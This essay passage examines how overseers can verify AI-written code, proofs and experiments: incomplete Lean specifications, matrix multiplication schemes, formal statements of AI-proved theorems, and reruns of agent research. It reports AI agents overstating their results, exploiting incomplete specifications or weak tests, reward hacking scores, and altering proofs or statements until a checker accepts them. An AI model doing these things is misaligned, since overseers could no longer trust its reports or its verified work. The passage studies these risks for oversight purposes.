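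One of their examples is a function from a protocol that shrinks a large problem in rounds. If the problem has size 2^10, the function picks a step k, and the round reduces the size to 2^(10 − k). Three things limit k: a maximum step, the final size, and the size at which the next piece of input has to join. Suppose the maximum step is 4, the final size is 2^2, and the next input joins at 2^7. The limits on k are then 4, 10 − 2 = 8, and 10 − 7 = 3, so the function returns the smallest, 3.

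An AI prover called Aleph proved two theorems about this function: that k never exceeds the maximum step and that it never overshoots the final size. Neither theorem covers the next input. A faulty version that ignored the next input would return 4 and skip the size 2^7, but still satisfy both theorems. So would a version that always returned 0, which would never shrink the problem. Klaus and colleagues present the theorems as necessary conditions, not as a complete specification, but an overseer who knew only that Lean had verified the function could easily believe that the theorems established more.

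For another function they proved something much stronger, that the Rust code agrees with a definition in a library of formalized cryptography. That definition serves as the reference, but few new features have a mathematical definition that somebody else has already written and checked.

AI has made proofs much easier to obtain. In the work that Klaus and colleagues described in May 2026, AI provers handled simple arithmetic and splitting a proof into cases well, but people had to find the facts that stay true on every pass of a loop. By October, Ye and colleagues' agents were finding such facts themselves. Klaus and colleagues also left designing specifications to people. The later results don't show that agents can do this, because Ye and colleagues chose a task that needs no written specification.

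Current benchmarks for verified code do little to show whether a specification matches what a user would want. Ye and colleagues list more than ten, including Verina, CLEVER, DafnyBench and Vero, and describe all of them as checking whether a program satisfies a specification. They add that even specifications prepared by hand for such benchmarks contain errors. An agent rewarded for meeting an incomplete specification can also drop behavior that the specification omits, just as it can exploit a weak test.

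An AI system could also write the specification, but then someone has to judge whether it is right. This is often less work than reading the code, because a specification can leave out how the program reaches its result. The overseer can also test the specification by asking which wrong programs it would allow. For example, trying "always return 0" on the two theorems above would have revealed the gap.

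An overseer can sometimes recover part of a reference for a new feature. Suppose a program that prints invoices gains an option to show prices in a second currency. When the option is off, the invoices should be the same as before, so the old program still serves as the reference under that precondition. Only the invoices with two currencies need a specification. People could approve a short, slow program that converts the prices in the most obvious way, and an agent could then replace it with a faster one and prove the two equal. Ye and colleagues point out that a reference can be the simplest correct algorithm, however slow it is. The approach suits prices, timetables and tax rules, where a simple program can express the whole requirement, but it does not help people decide where the second price should appear on the page.

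### Where each method carries over

The table shows how well each method suits four kinds of work. A function "without side effects" only computes a result. "Partly" means that the method gives useful evidence, but not enough on its own to justify accepting code without reading it.

| Method | Speeding up a function without side effects | Speeding up a whole application | Translating a program | Adding a feature |
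|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing test results with the old program's | Partly: rare inputs can escape | Partly: rare inputs and conditions can escape | Partly: 19 regressions escaped in Bun | Fails, except for behaviour that should not change |
| Automatic equivalence checker | Carries over for short code without loops, partly for the rest | Partly: only for small pieces | Partly: only for small pieces, with formal models of both languages | Fails: there is nothing to compare |
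| Proof of equality by an agent | Carries over | Partly: files and networks need formal models | Partly: both languages need formal models | Fails, unless people first approve a simple version |
| Proof of stated properties | Partly: usually covers less than equality | Partly: can rule out particular faults | Partly: can rule out particular faults | Partly: covers only what someone thought to state |
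| Review by people or AI | Partly: can catch leaks and other costs that equality omits | Partly: there is too much code to read closely | Partly: code that looks the same can behave differently | Partly: can question the specification itself |

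## Applying these methods to AI-written research

A research result, like a new feature, usually has no old version for comparison. An overseer can still accept some results without following how the AI reached them, because the claim itself fixes what would make it true. How far this works depends on what can check the claim:

| What can check it | Example | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
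| The result itself, by routine calculation | A way to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications | Whether it is new or useful |
| A formal proof | A theorem that no faster way exists | Whether the formal statement means what its name suggests |
| A repeated measurement | A training method that raises a model's score | Whether the comparison was fair, and why the method works |
| Expert judgment alone | An answer to an open-ended question | Nearly everything |

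One paper can contain claims of several kinds, so an overseer has to sort the claims and not the papers.

### Matrix multiplication schemes

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Suppose one matrix has the rows (a, b) and (c, d), and another has (e, f) and (g, h). Their product has four entries, the top left one being ae + bg, and the usual method needs eight multiplications to compute them all. In 1969, as Faisal (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

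```
p1 = (a + d)(e + h)      p5 = (a + b)h
p2 = (c + d)e            p6 = (c - a)(e + f)
p3 = a(f - h)            p7 = (b - d)(g + h)
p4 = d(g - e)
```

The top left entry is p1 + p4 − p5 + p7. Multiplying out the brackets gives:

(ae + ah + de + dh) + (dg − de) − (ah + bh) + (bg + bh − dg − dh) = ae + bg

Ten of the twelve terms cancel. The other three entries, p3 + p5, p2 + p4 and p1 − p2 + p3 + p6, work out the same way. The check doesn't depend on how Strassen found the seven products, so a reader can verify the scheme from its formulas alone.

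The calculation also never swaps the two factors of a product, so the letters can stand for blocks of numbers, for which xy and yx usually differ. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of blocks, so using the scheme on the blocks and again for each product of two blocks takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. A checker that treated xy and yx as equal would also accept a 4 × 4 scheme that Waksman published in 1970, which needs only 46 multiplications and is right for ordinary numbers but fails for blocks.

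DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) searched for matrix multiplication schemes by playing a game. For 4 × 4 matrices, the target is a grid of 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 numbers. Each number records whether the product of a particular pair of entries, one from each matrix, belongs in a particular entry of the answer. Each multiplication in a scheme has its own grid, and the scheme is correct exactly when these grids add up to the target. AlphaTensor subtracts one grid per move and wins when only zeros remain, so winning already shows that the scheme is correct. Anyone can repeat the check by adding up the grids.

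AlphaTensor found a scheme for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but only for arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. A position where the grids add up to 2 counts as zero in that arithmetic, so a scheme can pass a check modulo 2 and still be wrong for ordinary numbers.

AlphaEvolve (2025), which uses language models to rewrite the search program, found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The numerical search produces schemes with decimal coefficients that give only approximately the correct product, so AlphaEvolve rounds the coefficients to whole or half numbers and checks the rounded scheme exactly. Accepting a close match would have been risky, because some schemes with too few multiplications to be exact can still get arbitrarily close to the correct product.

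### Proofs that nobody has to read

Proving that no better scheme is possible takes an argument about every possible scheme, including those nobody has tried, so finding a scheme isn't enough, however good it is.

The number of operations needed to multiply two large n × n matrices grows roughly like n^ω. The usual method gives an exponent of 3, and Strassen's gives about 2.81. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that researchers had reached about 2.371 by 2024 and that many expected ω to be 2. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method that reaches 9/4. On November 24 it released a 111-page paper, written by an internal model, proving that no method does better. The paper also gives a lower bound of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for each n. For n = 100, this bound is 15,812, and the product has 10,000 entries.

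An overseer who relies on Lean has to read the formal statement and its definitions, but not the proof. The statement for ω is short. According to Maier, it defines programs that may add, subtract and multiply, counts each operation as one unit, requires the outputs to equal the matrix product exactly, and defines ω as the lowest achievable growth rate in the number of operations.

A tool called Comparator prevents an AI from changing the statement it is supposed to prove. According to Lean's documentation, the person who wants to be convinced controls a file containing the statement, and the other party supplies a proof of the same statement. Comparator rejects proofs that use axioms outside a permitted list. OpenAI packaged its result on ω for Comparator. In December, *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reported a full rebuild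 of the project, which both Lean's own checker and nanoda accepted.

The formal statement still differs slightly from the paper's because it leaves out division, which the paper allows. Maier points out that this makes little difference to ω, because Strassen showed in 1973 that divisions can be removed over infinite number systems without changing the exponent. But the Lean version does not cover the exact bound of n^(9/4)/2.

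The proofs of VP ≠ VNP show more clearly how a statement could go wrong. The permanent of a square table of numbers is found by picking one number from each row without using any column twice, multiplying the numbers picked, and adding up these products over every possible choice. The determinant uses the same products but subtracts half of them. In *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, Gil (2026) works out both for the table with rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9, getting 0 for the determinant and 450 for the permanent.

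There are fast ways to compute a determinant, but Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that there are none for the permanent, at least for circuits that only add and multiply. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) describes VP as the formulas such circuits can compute quickly and VNP as a larger group that includes the permanent. In November 2026, models at Anthropic and OpenAI proved that the two differ. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's proof consists of a 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean.

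Stating the theorem as "the permanent is hard to compute over every number system" would make it false. In arithmetic modulo 2, −1 equals 1, so the permanent equals the determinant, which is easy to compute. This mistake would be as harmless as the one in the misstated Fermat's Last Theorem, but a statement that was too weak would be dangerous. Jerrum and Snir proved in 1982 that the permanent is hard for circuits that cannot subtract. If the Lean definition of a circuit left out subtraction and negative constants, the kernel would accept a valid proof of this much easier theorem under the name VP ≠ VNP. Running several checkers, a precaution that the false Collatz disproof made more popular, would not help, because the proof itself would be valid.

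### When the statement is hard to check

Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call this "specification risk" and leave it to people. The amount of work involved varies widely and has little to do with the length of the proof. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17.4 million lines, which six checkers accepted and no human has read. But Mathlib, Lean's main library, already states the hypothesis in a few lines, using definitions that people have checked.

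The classification of finite simple groups is at the other extreme. It lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, which are collections of symmetries that can be combined. The list includes 26 exceptional building blocks called sporadic groups. The company Axiom has proved the classification in Lean. Xena estimates that the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully.

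According to Xena, the best evidence that this statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This makes some sense, because if a definition described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But the proof wouldn't expose a definition that is too broad. If one entry accidentally matched every finite simple group, the theorem would still be true but nearly worthless.

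Sometimes the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Xena counts 290 results with Lean code. About 38 of these have this problem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but an overseer who saw only that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily assume that the code covered the proof of the conjecture.

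The gap can also be small enough to miss. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n switches so as to satisfy a long list of conditions on three switches each. It holds that every algorithm needs about cⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed c greater than 1. Models at both companies disproved it in October. OpenAI's paper and its Lean file give these running times:

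paper: 2^O(n log log n / √log n)

Lean: 2^O(n (log log n)² / √log n)

Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) compares the two. The Lean version is slightly slower, but its exponent still grows more slowly than n, so it still refutes the hypothesis. Anthropic's Lean file contains its paper's main theorem, but AI models made that comparison, and according to the company's documentation, no person was known to have checked the statement. A volunteer, Totó Busnello, later read both companies' formal statements but did not compare them with the papers. Both files also measured time on a theoretical machine, while the papers used a model of an ordinary computer. Another volunteer, Carlos Toledo, reported on November 6 that he had closed this gap with further Lean proofs, though Claude wrote them and some connecting steps are still in prose.

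Even if the theorem is stated identically in the paper and in Lean, the paper's argument may be wrong. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that an AI translating a written proof into Lean can change the proof's meaning until Lean accepts it. They examined OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and concluded that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, though a competent reader can still compare two short statements. If the Lean statement is right, readers can rely on the Lean proof to know that the theorem is true, but those who want to learn the method from the paper can't assume that Lean has checked the written argument.

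### What a correct theorem leaves open

Lean also can't check whether a result is new. Novaknown reports that the mathematician Terence Tao tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, and 14 of them turned out to be in earlier papers.

People can also have a proof without noticing everything it shows. The paper on ω proves, as an intermediate step, that testing whether all the items in a list are different takes more than a fixed number of operations per item. According to *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026), this was the first bound of its kind for ordinary logic circuits and settled a question from the 1970s. OpenAI had not noticed this, and two outside mathematicians found it by reading the proof. The Lean file stated the bound for a different kind of network, and Go Check Yourself later formalized the step that carries it over to circuits.

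Experts can end up accepting a proof in their own field before they understand it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes a problem that he had partly solved in 2016 and always meant to return to. When OpenAI's model solved the rest, he presumed the proof was correct because there was a Lean version, but he expected to need time to digest it and found the model's account of its reasoning opaque. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) goes further and calls belief in such results basically an appeal to authority. That seems a little unfair, since a sceptic can read the Lean statement and run the checkers, though most people who accept the theorem will do neither.

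Re-explaining the proof takes longer, but it helps people understand the argument, which a checker cannot do. Maier lists several researchers who proved the upper bound of 9/4 again in their own ways. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) rewrites the argument for other specialists. This work would also have exposed any error in the original.

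The hardest question is often what a theorem means outside mathematics. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and lattice cryptography relies on the difficulty of problems such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position. In November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography by an internal Claude model, with proofs checked in Lean. Three support the security of some kinds of lattice system. The fourth describes an attack using a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems on lattices with extra structure in quasi-polynomial time, or roughly n^(c log n) steps for some constant c.

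People wanted to know whether the attack breaks ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the standards now replacing older cryptography, but a theorem of this form does not settle that. If n = 256, logarithms are base 2 and, for illustration, c = 1, the formula gives 256^8 = 2^64 steps, which a well-funded attacker might manage on ordinary computers. If c = 2, it gives 2^128 steps, which nobody could manage. Someone also has to work out how the problems in the theorem relate to the ones the standards use, and how large a quantum computer the attack would need.

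The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, addressed these questions in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026). It found that the attack does not break either standard, but expected it to improve, and advised organizations to continue moving to the new standards. A few days later, NIST, the US standards agency, said it remained confident in them. The panel avoided a long argument about whether the mathematics was right because the proofs were machine-checked, but it had to use its own judgment to forecast that the attack will improve, since no proof could have shown that.

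### Experiments

Much AI research consists of experiments, and the closest thing to a checker for an experiment is running it again. Two studies from 2026 tested whether agents can do this kind of research.

The research group Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as SDPO, a method people had recently published in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The agents could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. Each agent was scored by the share of SDPO's improvement that its own method achieved. For example, if SDPO raised a score from 50 to 60, a method that reached 51.5 would get 15%. Among models that had never seen the SDPO paper, GPT-5.6 Sol did best with 15%, while Claude Fable 5 got 2%. Two newer models that already knew about SDPO did better but did not fully solve the task. The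 agents' write-ups overstated what they had achieved.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used a "shadow evaluation", giving AI agents the main research questions from two unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer them, and the papers' original authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the graders clearly rejected both of the agents' papers. A second model, running in different software, failed in the same way.

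Two papers are a small sample, and authors might be hard to please when someone else approaches their question differently. But they know the question better than any ordinary reviewer, and Kirgis and colleagues chose them as graders because blind peer review is overloaded and erratic. Epoch AI's study uses a numerical measure, so its result does not depend on graders' taste, but it tests only one invention.

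A rerun could check much of what an agent reports in either study, including whether the code runs, whether it reaches the stated score, and what it cost. It could also expose lucky results, but only if it uses new random numbers. Suppose an agent tries 20 variants of a method, none of which makes any difference, and scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about one point. On average, the best of the 20 will look about 1.9 points better. Repeating that run with the same random numbers would reproduce the 1.9 points, while runs with new ones would show no improvement on average. If the agent has also tuned its method to the test questions, the rerun needs new questions as well.

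Other claims would pass any number of reruns even if they were false. If an agent tuned its own method for days but ran the older one with default settings, every rerun would repeat the same unfair comparison. A rerun also wouldn't show why a method works. An agent might credit a new formula for a gain that came from longer training, and finding that out takes a different experiment that removes the formula but keeps the training time. A rerun also could not have settled whether a paper answered its question, which the original authors in Kirgis's study had to decide.

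### Whether more research can become checkable

The best argument that these methods can work for AI-written research is how quickly the effort needed for formal proof has fallen. People expected a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem to take years, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. Claude finished one in about eleven days in August 2026, using only Lean's three standard axioms and leaving no gaps, according to the company's timeline in *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. In September, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) observed that nobody needs to write Lean code by hand any more. Statements should also get easier to check, since later readers can rely on definitions that people have already read and added to a shared library.

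Researchers can also make experiments easier to check by fixing the measure and the baseline before an agent starts, keeping some test questions hidden, and requiring code that anyone can rerun. Epoch AI did something like this with the vague-sounding question "can AI invent training methods?" by naming a method to beat.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The two studies of AI research fit this pattern. Fermat's Last Theorem arguably does too, because mathematicians had settled the statement and a proof long before Claude began. If the chasm reflects the nature of the work, making proofs easier to produce will widen it, because that speeds up the part that was already checkable and leaves people with more results to interpret.

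Using a score to make a research question checkable also encourages reward hacking, in which the AI raises the score without meeting the research goal. A formal proof would be harder to game, but nobody knows how to state the answers to most questions in AI research as theorems.

Both sides could be right about different parts of the same project. Lean could settle one part of the lattice papers, but another part needed a panel. The parts that no checker can settle are harder for an overseer than for the AI. Future agents may well choose good questions and interpret their results correctly, but without a checker for those choices, an overseer could learn this only by having experts judge the work, as the original authors did for Kirgis and colleagues. Experts can read far fewer papers than agents can write.
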